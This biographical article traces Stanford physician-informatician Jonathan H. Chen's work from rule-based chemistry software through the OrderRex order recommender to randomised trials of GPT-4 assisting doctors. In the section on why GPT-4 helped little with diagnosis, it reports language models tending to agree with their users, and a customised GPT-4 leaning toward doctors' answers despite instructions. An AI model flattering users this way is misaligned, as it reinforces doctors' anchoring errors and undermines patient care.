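# Jonathan H. Chen: physician and informatics researcher at Stanford

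## Software work, a computer science doctorate and a medical degree

Jonathan H. Chen is an internal medicine physician with a doctorate in computer science. He leads a research group at Stanford University that studies how doctors and computers can make better decisions together. His combination of degrees is unusual. When he applied, around 2000 to 2002, most universities expected future physician-scientists to take their doctorate in a laboratory subject such as biochemistry or immunology, he recalled in the Stanford Department of Medicine interview *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine* (2026).

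Chen's field is biomedical informatics, the study of how to store, analyse and use medical data and knowledge. Much of that data comes from electronic health records, the computer files that hold each hospital patient's notes, test results and orders. Chen says clinicians spend most of their computer time reading these records rather than adding to them, and one case he reviewed ran to 5,000 pages. Software can help by giving clinicians advice or information while they make decisions about a patient. Such programs are called clinical decision support.

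Chen started with expert systems for chemistry. In an expert system, human specialists write down rules and the program reasons from them. Machine learning programs instead derive their behaviour from data, such as the records of past patients. A language model such as GPT-4 is machine learning applied to text. It works by guessing the next word, which is why Chen calls it "autocomplete on steroids". Its developers then have people pick the better of several answers and adjust the model towards those choices.

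### College at 13, software and a layoff

Chen entered college at 13 through a programme at California State University, Los Angeles, which admits children from junior high school if they do well on a test and seem emotionally ready. About thirty other students were in the same position. Transferring to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) at 15 was harder, because he had to live alone in a dormitory on a very large campus. He joined the pre-medical clubs and sat the medical school entrance test, but at 18 or 19 he did not feel the calling that applicants were supposed to have, and he preferred programming. According to UC Irvine School of Medicine's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025), he switched from pre-medical studies to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Doximity, an online network for doctors, lists the dates of his UCLA degree as 1996–2000.

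Chen then took a software job unrelated to biology. At 19, he was earning a six-figure salary writing web applications, mostly in Java. After about a year, the dot-com bubble burst and the company laid off a third of its staff, including Chen. He found another job and was good at it, but doubted it would make a satisfying career.

When the idea of medical school came up again, Chen decided to apply only to joint MD-PhD programmes where he could do the PhD in computer science. Anything more ordinary, he reasoned, would not justify leaving a good job. The University of California, Irvine was open to this, and another student in its physician-scientist programme had begun the same combination a couple of years earlier. Irvine also had funding for work combining the two subjects. Baldi, the computer scientist who became Chen's doctoral adviser, lists a grant of about $4.7 million from the US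 National Library of Medicine that began in July 2002, and a federal training grant in biomedical informatics later supported Chen's chemistry research. Whether the funding influenced his admission is not documented.

### Predicting a reaction from rules

Pierre Baldi, a mathematician by training, directed Irvine's Institute for Genomics and Bioinformatics. There, Chen took up the problem of predicting what a chemical reaction will produce, given the starting molecules and a reagent (the substance a chemist adds to change them). He picked chemistry because he found it fun and because his time in industry had persuaded him that he needed strong technical skills before anything else. By his own description, he built AI systems that could do a student's organic chemistry homework.

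The problem also matters outside the classroom. Chemists who design a drug usually work backwards from the molecule they want to ingredients they can buy. Suggesting backward steps is fairly easy, but many of the suggestions fail. A route that works for one molecule can fail for a near-identical one because an extra oxygen-hydrogen (OH) group destroys the reagent. The traditional remedy was to attach exceptions to each suggestion ("not if an OH group is present"), but the list of exceptions keeps growing. In *No electron left behind* (2009), Chen and Baldi proposed running the suggested reaction forwards on a computer to check whether it produces the target.

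To do that, they needed reaction rules, each of which describes an arrangement of atoms and bonds and how to change it. Most earlier programs used one rule for a whole reaction, from starting material to final product. Chen and Baldi instead wrote rules for elementary steps, each a single movement of electrons that breaks or makes bonds, and the program chained the steps together. They wrote more than 1,500 rules by hand. To each rule they could attach a short code stating where the electrons start and end up, which the program uses to draw the curved arrows that chemists use to explain a mechanism.

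A reagent, in this system, is a ranked list of rules. The program tries the highest-ranked rule first and works down until one fits. It applies that rule, then looks for the next step in the result. The full list for hydrobromic acid (HBr) has 92 rules, of which these five are enough for a simple case:

| Priority | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hydride shift from a tertiary carbon | A hydrogen moves, with two electrons, from a neighbouring carbon to the positively charged one |
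| 7 | Anion addition | A negative ion bonds to the positively charged carbon |
| 3 | Acid addition, tertiary | The acid's hydrogen joins one end of a double bond; the charge lands on a carbon attached to three others |
| 2 | Acid addition, secondary | The same, but the charge lands on a carbon attached to two others |
| 1 | Acid addition, general | The same, with no condition on where the charge lands |

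Propene, for example, is a chain of three carbons with a double bond between the first and second. Nothing carries a charge at the start, so the top two rules don't apply. The tertiary rule doesn't apply either, because no carbon in propene has three carbon neighbours, but the secondary rule does. Two electrons from the double bond attach the acid's hydrogen to the first carbon, and the two electrons that held the hydrogen to the bromine stay with the bromine. The middle carbon now has a positive charge, and the bromine is a free bromide ion with a negative charge.

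The program goes back to the top of the list. The hydride shift fails because it needs a neighbouring carbon with exactly one hydrogen, and both neighbours have three. Anion addition succeeds. In Chen and Baldi's notation, the rule is `[C+:1].[-:2]>>[C+0:1][+0:2]`. The left side shows a positive carbon and a separate negative atom, and the right side shows the same two atoms, bonded and neutral. The matching electron code, `2=1`, moves two electrons from atom 2 to atom 1. The product is 2-bromopropane, the textbook result, with the bromine on the middle carbon.

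The ranking of the rules encodes much of the chemistry. If acid addition ranked above anion addition, the program could add a second positive charge to a molecule that already had one, which is very unlikely in a real reaction. With 3-methylbut-1-ene in place of propene, the charge first forms beside a carbon bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen. The hydride shift then applies before the bromide can bond, so the bromine ends up one carbon further along than a quick reading would suggest. The program can flag such rearrangements, which chemists planning a synthesis rarely want.

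Every rule must also balance, so each atom on the left has a numbered partner on the right. For propene, each side has three carbons, seven hydrogens and one bromine. Chemists often write reactions that don't balance, putting "HBr" over the arrow or omitting the water that a reaction gives off. A reader can fill in the gap, but a program that chains steps together cannot, because an atom lost in one step is missing from every later step. The numbering also identifies which atom the electron code refers to.

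Chen and Baldi could reuse their rules because they worked with small steps. To model aqueous sulphuric acid adding water to a double bond, they could keep almost all of the hydrobromic acid rules and swap one, so that the charged carbon picks up a hydroxyl group instead of bromide. They built just over 80 reagents this way. Their model of sodium hydroxide covers several families of reaction that textbooks teach under separate names. Chaining the steps occasionally gave an answer they had not expected. In one case the program went past a simple reduction and closed a ring, because the intermediate could react with another part of the same molecule.

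Chen and Baldi wrote more than 4,500 test reactions to check the system's accuracy, including some where the right answer is that nothing happens, and reran all of them before accepting any change to the rules. That guards well against breaking something that used to work. It is weaker evidence of accuracy on reactions the two had not thought of, since they wrote both the rules and the tests. Users provided an outside check because they could challenge predictions. There were more than 3,000 users and a few dozen challenges, fewer than five of which exposed a real error. This is encouraging, though many of the challengers were students who had misunderstood the chemistry, and students are not the people most likely to spot a subtle mistake.

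### Reaction Explorer

Chen and Baldi turned their program into a teaching system, Reaction Explorer, and described an early version in the *Journal of Chemical Education* in 2008. In Synthesis Explorer, one part of the system, the student is given a target molecule and has to find a sequence of reactions that makes it. In another part, Mechanism Explorer, the student supplies the curved arrows. Reaction Explorer also has ungraded drills that hide one component of a reaction, much like flashcards. The program computes each result within about a second instead of looking it up, so it can generate and grade new problems, and students can combine chemicals in ways no instructor planned for.

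In courses at Irvine, students who used the system scored about 10% better on examinations than students who did not. Chen and Baldi rightly call this evidence correlative. Keen students may have been more likely to use the software, and the comparison cannot separate that from an effect of the software.

A company, Reaction Explorer, LLC, took the system beyond the university. Stanford Bio-X, an interdisciplinary institute to which Chen belongs, describes him as a co-founder and says the company was founded before his medical training. Baldi, also a co-founder, dates it to 2010, a year before Chen's medical degree, so the two accounts agree only if "medical training" means the hospital years after graduation. The publisher John Wiley & Sons then offered the system with its online chemistry courses, after Irvine had taught with it for more than three years, according to Knowledgespeak's *Wiley,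 Reaction Explorer partnership to offer interactive organic chemistry learning system*. Chen says that students around the world used it for over a decade. He had not planned for education to be one of the main products of his doctorate, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jonathan Chen* entry dates to 2009.

### What the rules could not do

Chen and Baldi acknowledged that covering modern organic chemistry might take hundreds of reagent models, and that each new rule was harder to add than the last because it had to fit in with all the existing ones. They considered having a computer extract rules from published reactions, but the big databases restricted access, and their entries were noisy, seldom balanced and almost always missing the intermediate steps.

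Reaction Explorer, an expert system, could supply what the databases lacked. In 2011 Matthew Kayala and Chloé-Agathe Azencott, both then in Baldi's group, published *Learning to Predict Chemical Reactions* with Chen and Baldi. They used Reaction Explorer's output as training data for machine learning. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Chemical Reactions*, a companion conference paper by Kayala and Baldi, describes the method and its results.

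The learning system treats each reaction step as a pairing of a source, where electrons are available, with a sink, which can accept them. It starts by listing every possible pair rather than working from a list of allowed transformations. An average molecule in the data had 44 sources and 50 sinks, so two copies of it could react in 2,200 ways, nearly all of them chemically pointless. The correct answers came from Reaction Explorer, which covered 2,752 combinations of reactants and conditions. It marked 2,989 steps as productive, meaning that they lead towards the main product, and about 6.14 million as unproductive.

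Kayala and Baldi trained the system in two stages. First, neural networks learned to predict which atoms were likely to react, and this filter removed 94% of the unproductive steps while losing fewer than 0.1% of the productive ones. A second set of networks then compared the remaining steps in pairs and learned to rank the more productive one higher. On cases held back from training, the system ranked the productive steps above all the unproductive ones 89.1% of the time. The figure rose to 99.9% when up to four unproductive steps were allowed among them.

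Those scores measure agreement with Reaction Explorer, so they cannot by themselves show that the learned system predicted reactions better than Reaction Explorer did. A more informative test used reactions that close rings of seven or eight atoms. Reaction Explorer had no rules for these, so it predicted nothing when such a ring could form. The learned system had never seen one in training either, but it ranked plausible ring-closing steps at the top. Kayala and Baldi give only a few examples, which they selected themselves, but the rule-based program could not have produced any of them unless someone wrote another rule.

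Baldi's group continued in this direction. By 2012 it had extended the method to more classes of reaction, added examples from graduate textbooks, and put the result online as ReactionPredictor. In *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* (2025), also from Baldi's group, Miller, Dashuta, Rudisill and colleagues write that rule-based programs are fast, but that any fixed set of rules is inherently limiting because the possible reactions are endless. They add that machine-learning predictions are harder to interpret than those of methods based on quantum chemistry. With Reaction Explorer, a student who doubts a prediction can read the rule that produced it.

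### The rotation that changed the plan

Chen planned to gain medical knowledge, graduate and return to industry, perhaps as a consultant, rather than practise medicine. In his third year of medical school, he did a clerkship in internal medicine on the hospital wards. He expected to be at the bottom of the hierarchy, listening to sick people complain, and was surprised by how much he liked it.

Chen was drawn to clinical medicine by the chance to work in a team on problems that mattered and by the need to make decisions. A research abstract can leave a question open, but on a ward, he told the Stanford Department of Medicine, "Either you prescribe the medicine or you don't". He completed his medical degree in 2011 and went to Stanford for a residency in internal medicine.

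## Hospital medicine and learning from patient records

Chen finished his residency in 2014, according to Doximity. He then took a research fellowship in medical informatics at the Palo Alto hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), dated 2015 in a copy of his Stanford profile. The same profile lists board certifications in internal medicine (2014) and clinical informatics (2017). In 2017 he joined Stanford's Center for Biomedical Informatics Research as an assistant professor, according to Stanford University's *Chen Lab* page. He kept seeing patients, partly for research ideas and partly for "the concrete rewards of caring for real people", as Stanford University's page *Jonathan H. Chen, MD, PhD* puts it.

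### OrderRex

Most of a doctor's decisions on a ward are recorded as clinical orders, which are instructions for tests, drugs, consultations or procedures. Hospitals give doctors order sets, which are checklists written by a committee for common situations such as admitting someone with pneumonia. Order sets share a drawback with the rules in Reaction Explorer, which is that people have to write each one by hand and keep it current. Chen's alternative, OrderRex, learns from the orders that doctors placed for earlier patients. It is a recommender system, software that suggests items that tended to accompany the present ones in past cases, much as an online shop shows what other customers bought.

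Chen published the first version in 2015 with Podchiyska and Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering, genetics and medicine. They wanted to reduce the differences in how doctors treat similar patients. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a plain-language account of the study, gives the example that a quarter of heart attack patients did not get the aspirin they should have. The program was trained on one year of Stanford records, covering more than 18,000 patients. For a separate group of patients, it used the first four hours of each record, roughly the time in the emergency room, to list the ten most likely next orders. Its lists were more accurate than a fixed "best-seller" list of the hospital's most common orders. The same method also predicted which patients would die within 30 days, or need life support within a week, about as well as existing risk scores did.

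*Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, a 2016 conference paper by Chen, the Palo Alto VA geriatrics specialist Mary Goldstein and colleagues, used an expanded collection of records, with more than 11 million entries on over 74,000 patients. There were about 27,000 kinds of entry, including drugs, laboratory tests, scans, results and diagnoses, but most kinds were rare. The researchers dropped any that appeared fewer than 256 times, which left about 3,000 kinds and kept 95% of the entries. After they removed routine instructions such as checking vital signs, the program had 1,270 orders to choose from.

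For each pair of items, OrderRex counts how many patients had both within 24 hours, how many had only one, and how many had neither. It uses these counts to rank possible orders in two lists. "Common Orders" puts the most likely order first, while "Related Orders" favours orders that are unusually frequent in similar cases.

To see how the two lists can differ, suppose the records cover 10,000 patients, 100 of whom came in with suspected meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord.

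| Order | 100 patients with suspected meningitis | 9,900 other patients | Rank by likelihood | Rank by specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 95 (95%) | 8,910 (90%) | 1 | 3 |
| Ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) | 90 (90%) | 1,485 (15%) | 2 | 2 |
| Spinal fluid culture | 60 (60%) | 99 (1%) | 3 | 1 |

The blood count is the most likely order, but nearly every patient in the hospital gets one. Its odds are 95 to 5 with suspected meningitis and 8,910 to 990 without, so the diagnosis only about doubles them. The odds of a spinal fluid culture are 60 to 40 with suspected meningitis and 99 to 9,801 without, so they are nearly 150 times higher with the diagnosis.

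OrderRex requires this odds ratio to be above 1 and sorts the second list by P-value, the probability that a link at least this strong would appear by chance if the order and the diagnosis were unrelated. Sorting by P-value rather than by the ratio stops an order from reaching the top because of one or two unusual cases. A doctor would probably remember the blood count unaided, so the first list mostly saves the doctor from searching for it, while the second is more likely to contain something the doctor had overlooked.

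### How quickly old records lose their value

A program that learns from past orders assumes that doctors will go on ordering in much the same way. To check, Chen and Goldstein's group compared the orders most specific to each admission diagnosis in 2009 with those in 2012. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = Σ (1 − p) pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ, with p = 0.98

Here Aₖ is the share of the top k items that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth k. The weights shrink as k grows, so agreement near the top counts most. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. For chemotherapy admissions, the two lists had different first items (A₁ = 0) but shared eight of their top ten (A₁₀ = 0.8), and the overall score was 0.67.

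Pneumonia scored only 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, its list included respiratory isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012, most of the items at the top were antibiotics. Staff turnover may have contributed to changes like this, since about a third of the people placing orders in one year were gone by the next.

The age of the data also affected predictions. When the program suggested ten orders for patients admitted in 2013, doctors went on to place 30% of them if it had been trained on 2009 records and 37% if it had been trained on 2012 records. Training on records from 2009 through 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone.

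In 2017 the group found that older records helped if the program gave them less weight, halving it for about every four months of age. A year-old record then counts for an eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old record for about one five-hundredth. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Stanford Doctors Urge Realism Towards Machine Learning* calls the figure the half-life of clinical data, and Fierce Healthcare's *Stanford researchers bring expectations for AI back down to earth* (2017) calls it a shelf life. Both descriptions are too broad, because the figure comes from predicting doctors' orders at one hospital. Records of how a disease progresses may well stay useful longer. Old data was also still useful for predicting orders, since even a model trained only on 2009 records did so better than the hospital's own order sets.

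### Is common practice good practice?

OrderRex predicts what doctors usually do, which may not be what they should do. Chen asked whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". If three-quarters of heart attack patients get aspirin, aspirin will rank high among the program's suggestions, reminding doctors who would have forgotten it. But if most doctors order a needless scan, the scan will rank high too. The usual accuracy test would count that suggestion as correct, because it only compares suggestions with what doctors ordered next.

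In a 2018 study that Stanford Health Care summarises, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the number of each clinician's patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually low patient mortality and 110 had unusually high patient mortality. The researchers then trained a recommender on the patients of each group, and another on the patients of all the clinicians. Across six common diagnoses, the lists learned from all the clinicians' patients agreed best with clinical guidelines, ahead of those learned from the low-mortality group.

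This is somewhat reassuring about learning from the crowd, but the crowd's recommender learned from 5,230 patients and the other two from 1,046 each, so it may have done better just because it had more data. Agreement with guidelines is also only an indirect measure of how well patients do.

In *ClinicNet* (2020), a later paper with Chen as last author, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues replaced the pair counts with a neural network. Doctors placed 32% of the orders it predicted, compared with 15% of those in the hospital's order sets, while both methods included about the same share of all the orders doctors placed. The network had the same limitation as the earlier model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learned suggestions may not be suitable where past ordering was wrong. They say committees should keep writing order sets. They also had the network predict which existing order set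 a doctor would want, so that the software helps doctors find order sets but people remain responsible for what those sets contain.

### The 2017 essay on prediction and hype

In June 2017 Chen published the essay *Machine Learning and Prediction in Medicine* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Steven Asch, a physician at Stanford and the Palo Alto VA who had also worked on the order predictions. They borrowed the idea of the "hype cycle" and placed machine learning at its peak of inflated expectations, after which enthusiasm for a technology drops into a trough of disillusionment and then recovers as people learn what it is good for.

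Nine months earlier, the same journal had published a much more hopeful essay, *Predicting the Future* (Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016). Obermeyer and Emanuel expected algorithms for prognosis to come into use within five years, and thought machines would displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists in "years, not decades". They expected better diagnosis to take about a decade, partly because doctors often lack a firm standard for deciding who has a disease such as sepsis.

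Chen and Asch's central premise is that doctors cannot learn what to change from an accurate prediction alone. Palliative care consultations and infusions of norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, both strongly predict death. Stopping either to save lives would be absurd, because doctors use them for patients who are already very ill. Chen told Black (2017), in *Stanford's Jonathan H. Chen on Predictive AI, Medicine, and Hype*, that one inspiration was an email exchange about a new score for predicting which children would die in intensive care. Others thought the score was valuable, but Chen asked whether it would save any of the children.

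*From algorithms to action* (2024) explains that a model of this kind estimates a patient's chances on the assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as before. If doctors change treatment because of the prediction, that assumption no longer holds. Finding out whether the change helps requires a study of cause and effect, such as a randomised trial, or explicit assumptions about what causes what.

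Obermeyer and Emanuel had already conceded that "predictors are not causes". They were more hopeful because some decisions need only a good forecast. Their work on metastatic cancer had identified large groups of patients with death rates close to 100%, and others with rates as low as 10%. People with a serious illness make choices that depend on how long they are likely to live, even if no treatment can change it. Reading an X-ray is similar, because the doctor mainly wants to know what the picture shows.

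The premise is much weaker in these cases, and Chen and Asch allowed for them. They thought algorithms could usefully sort patients by risk by answering limited questions, such as whether someone will have a heart attack within ten years. They ruled out exact forecasts for individuals, because identical twins with the same recorded history must get the same prediction even though their lives can turn out very differently. Chen also told Black that automated image recognition could be almost routine within ten years. The two essays disagree more about how soon the technology will improve care than about what it can do.

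Chen and Asch also argued that a model's accuracy may come mostly from cases that are already obvious to a doctor. If 90 of 100 patients have a clear outlook, a model that gets those 90 right and guesses the other ten by tossing a coin will be about 95% accurate, but the doctor will learn nothing new from it. This is a good reason to test models separately on the uncertain cases. Doctors may still have something to learn, since Chen and Asch also wrote that they routinely overestimate how long patients will live by a factor of three.

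The last worry was a backlash. Chen pointed to the collapse of enthusiasm for AI in the 1980s, and to disappointed hopes for stem cells and the Human Genome Project. He told Black that if early promises fail, longer-term work becomes harder to fund. He thought a reaction had already begun when IBM, which was selling its Watson system to hospitals, fell out with the MD Anderson cancer centre. There was certainly hype to object to. The investor Vinod Khosla had said that same month, according to Fierce Healthcare, that he could not imagine why a human oncologist would add value. Chen's historical examples are analogies, though, and don't show how much useful research a backlash prevents.

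In 2017, Chen and Asch forecast that doctors and software together would do better than either alone. They wanted hospitals to compare software with the care that doctors actually give, rather than with perfection. Chen later came to see language models as a real change. The question he and Asch raised about usefulness is still current. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, says the key issue for predictive models is no longer accuracy alone but whether clinicians can rely on the predictions, act on them and improve care.

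### Would doctors use it?

Chen told Black that the analysis was "almost the easy step". The hard part, he said, was the "last mile", where somebody has to see a prediction, decide what to do about it and get the patient treated. OrderRex had been tested only against old records until his group gave it to doctors between October 2018 and December 2019.

*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 43 physicians. Andre Kumar is a hospital physician at Stanford. The team also included Altman, Asch, Goldstein and Mark Musen of the Center for Biomedical Informatics Research. A US National Institutes of Health career development grant, K01ES026837, partly funded the work under the Big Data to Knowledge programme.

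Each physician worked through five simulated cases on a copy of the hospital's ordering screen. OrderRex was available in three of the five, chosen at random, and the physicians could ignore it. In every case, they could search for orders and open the usual order sets. The patients' conditions changed in response to the orders. In the meningitis case, the patient improved if the physician immediately ordered a spinal tap and antibiotics, and got worse if the physician first waited 45 minutes for a brain scan.

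A panel of four physicians, including Kumar and Chen, scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). Their independent scores agreed only moderately, so they met to reach a consensus. Having people who had worked on the system score the orders was a weakness, but scoring orders rather than each physician's overall performance reduced the risk of favouritism.

| Per case | Median without OrderRex | Median with OrderRex | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
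|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.11 points (−0.41 to 0.20) |
| Orders placed | 15 | 16 | × 1.09 (1.01 to 1.17) |
| Total score | 82 | 91 | × 1.06 (1.01 to 1.12) |
| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 | × 0.90 (0.83 to 0.99) |
| Minutes taken | 5.7 | 6.35 | × 1.05 (0.94 to 1.19) |

The estimated effects allow for differences between cases and between physicians, so they need not match the gap between the medians. The first row gives the main result. On a scale from −10 to +10, the interval makes a large drop in the average quality of orders unlikely, but gives no sign of an improvement. The rise in total score is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because a physician who places more orders collects more points, and the score ignores cost. Kumar and colleagues warn that one extra order per case could become expensive across a health system.

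Physicians' acceptance of the tool was much clearer. They used its suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where suggestions were available, or 98%. In the survey afterwards, 96% said they would find the system useful in their job. They were also more likely to find the orders they wanted in its lists than through manual search. Although 88% said it would let them finish tasks more quickly, the timings show no such saving. The physicians may have used the whole hour because they had it, or used the time they saved to think about the case. Either way, their approval is poor evidence that the tool helped them, and even weaker evidence that it would help patients. They also knew when OrderRex was on and had just been given an introduction to it.

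*Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a very similar experiment with 34 physicians and five simulated emergencies. Given the overlap in design and authors, it was probably an earlier stage of the same testing, so counting it as independent support would be a mistake.

The trial was also a weak test for harmful advice. In one of the five cases, no possible order had a negative score, and in another only one did. All five cases were emergencies with a fairly clear diagnosis, the kind for which the physicians thought OrderRex would be most useful. The suggestions came from records that ended in 2014, at least four years out of date by the group's own estimate of how quickly such data age. A trial in a working hospital could have addressed much of this, but commercial record systems had no widely accepted, open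 way to add a tool like OrderRex to the ordering screen.

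## Testing doctors with language models, and testing for harm

OrderRex could suggest the next order, but it could not answer a doctor's questions about what might be wrong with a patient. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could answer them in ordinary English. Chen had warned about hype in 2017, but he told the Stanford Department of Medicine that when he saw a preview version of GPT-4, he felt he needed to "throw away half of my research program."

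Chen told UC Irvine School of Medicine that the more relevant question about language models was "what happens when we give these tools to humans". He did not test the models on multiple-choice questions because he expected many other researchers to do so and thought such questions had little to do with a doctor's work.

### Two versions of a theorem

Chen expected doctors using GPT-4 to do better than either doctors or GPT-4 alone. This was in line with the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, which Charles Friedman put forward in 2009. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates it as the claim that someone "working in partnership with an information resource" does better than the same person would alone. For years, Chen's own wording was that "human + computer will outperform either alone".

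Chen's version is stronger, because it adds a second condition:

- Friedman: person with computer > person alone
- Chen: person with computer > person alone, *and* person with computer > computer alone

If a doctor scores 70 on a set of cases, a program scores 90, and the doctor using the program scores 80, then Friedman's version holds and Chen's fails. The difference between the two versions matters little when software cannot handle a whole case by itself, but GPT-4 could. Although they are called theorems, both versions are predictions that an experiment can contradict.

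### The diagnosis trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2024) tested 50 US physicians in late 2023. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents. Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford, was the first author and Chen was the last. The team also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Arnold Milstein, who directs Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center.

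Half the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, while the other half had only the references. Each physician had an hour for up to six simulated cases based on real patients. The cases have never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so the score mostly measured reasoning. Two graders marked each answer without knowing which group it came from and discussed scores that differed by more than 10%. The three main graders included Jason Hom, a hospital physician at Stanford, and Adam Rodman, an internist and medical historian at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

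The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or a small loss is possible. There was no clear difference in speed either.

GPT-4's median score without a doctor was 92%, which surprised people. Its estimated lead over physicians with only the usual references was 16 points (2 to 30). This was a secondary analysis and deserves less weight than the main comparison. It rests on three runs through the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own. Even so, the result counts against Chen's version of the theorem, at least for doctors who have a chatbot and no help in using it.

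### The management trial

Choosing what to do for a patient is a different skill from diagnosing the disease, and there is often no single right answer. A doctor might biopsy a two-centimetre lump in the lung immediately if the patient is unlikely to return for follow-up, but only repeat the scans if the patient has a short life expectancy.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied decisions of this kind with 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The two groups of 46 had the same choice of tools as in the diagnosis trial, but the five cases were new. Experts had written them for teaching, basing them on real patients but not copying any single one. For each case, a panel of five agreed on a list of reasonable answers and the points for each. The lists were so thorough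 that nobody was likely to score near 100%, so a score of 40% is not a failing mark.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The estimated difference was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have made doctors pause and think about the patient's circumstances. They also raise the possibility that the GPT-4 group scored higher because it wrote more, since graders gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones.

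GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7% over 25 answers, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The interval for that difference runs from about 9 points in favour of one to 7 points in favour of the other, so either could be better. GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher than unassisted physicians, but the interval for that difference (−0.7 to 15.4) just includes zero. This trial therefore supports Friedman's version of the theorem but does not settle whether Chen's is true.

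*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, lists four possible reasons why the two trials' results differ: the type of task, the information available, the scoring and the way doctors used the model. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors. Both trials also used a model that is now several generations old, when chatbots were new to many of the doctors.

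### Why didn't GPT-4 help more with diagnosis?

Chen's first explanation is that the doctors were unfamiliar with chatbots. He recalled in 2026 that a third of them had never used one and another third had used one once or twice. The figures in the published table for the diagnosis trial are lower: 8 of the 50 had never used one, 6 had used one once and 15 used one less than monthly. Goh and colleagues estimated a benefit of 5 points for physicians who used chatbots more than monthly and about zero for the rest, but the intervals were wide and overlapped heavily. Neither trial compared trained users with untrained ones.

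He also blames anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first idea, combined with models' tendency to agree with their users. If a doctor asks whether a breathless patient might have heart failure, the model will probably agree that it's a good suggestion. Chen traces this tendency to the human ratings used in training, since people like agreement. He advises doctors to let the model assess the case before telling it what they think.

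Chen also warns of automation bias, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. This is a poor explanation for the diagnosis trial's results, because doctors who simply copied GPT-4's answers would have scored much closer to 92%. More likely, they relied on it too little or asked it the wrong things. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not test the proposed explanations, including poor prompting, anchoring and the dismissal of correct suggestions.

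### A redesigned workflow

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, with Chen and Horvitz as senior authors, tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors worked with the model. They customised a version of GPT-4 to give its own diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's, point out disagreements and invite discussion. Participants also saw a short demonstration and pasted in the whole case, so their skill at writing prompts mattered much less.

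The 70 participants worked on the same type of case as in the diagnosis trial, with the same scoring. One group saw the model's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. The second group's initial answers, written without AI, also served as the baseline.

| | Average score | Gain over baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
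| Doctor first, then model | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

This is good evidence that how doctors use a model matters, though some of the doctor-first group's gain may have come from a second look at the case. A fairer baseline would have let doctors revise their answers without AI too. On the final diagnosis and next steps, revising after seeing the model's opinion raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

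The trial also partly tests Chen's advice. Overall scores did not differ clearly between the two orders, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The transcripts suggest a possible reason. The model's opinions seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. They noticed this only afterwards, so the finding is exploratory.

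Even with the new workflow, doctors did not beat GPT-4 alone. The paper gives the model's score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither workflow's score differed significantly from the model's. The results again fit Friedman's version of the theorem but still did not support Chen's.

### Written cases and real patients

No patient's treatment depended on these answers. Clinicians had already collected the facts, discarded most of the irrelevant ones and written up the rest. A doctor on a ward has to do that first, often with a patient who is confused or leaves something out. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this and say their diagnosis results do not justify letting a model diagnose without a physician's oversight.

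In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, including Chen, Goh and Rodman, trained a language model to grade answers as physicians do. Its grades reproduced the main findings of both GPT-4 trials. This suggests the grading was consistent, but the model had learned from the original graders' marks, so it would also have learned their mistakes.

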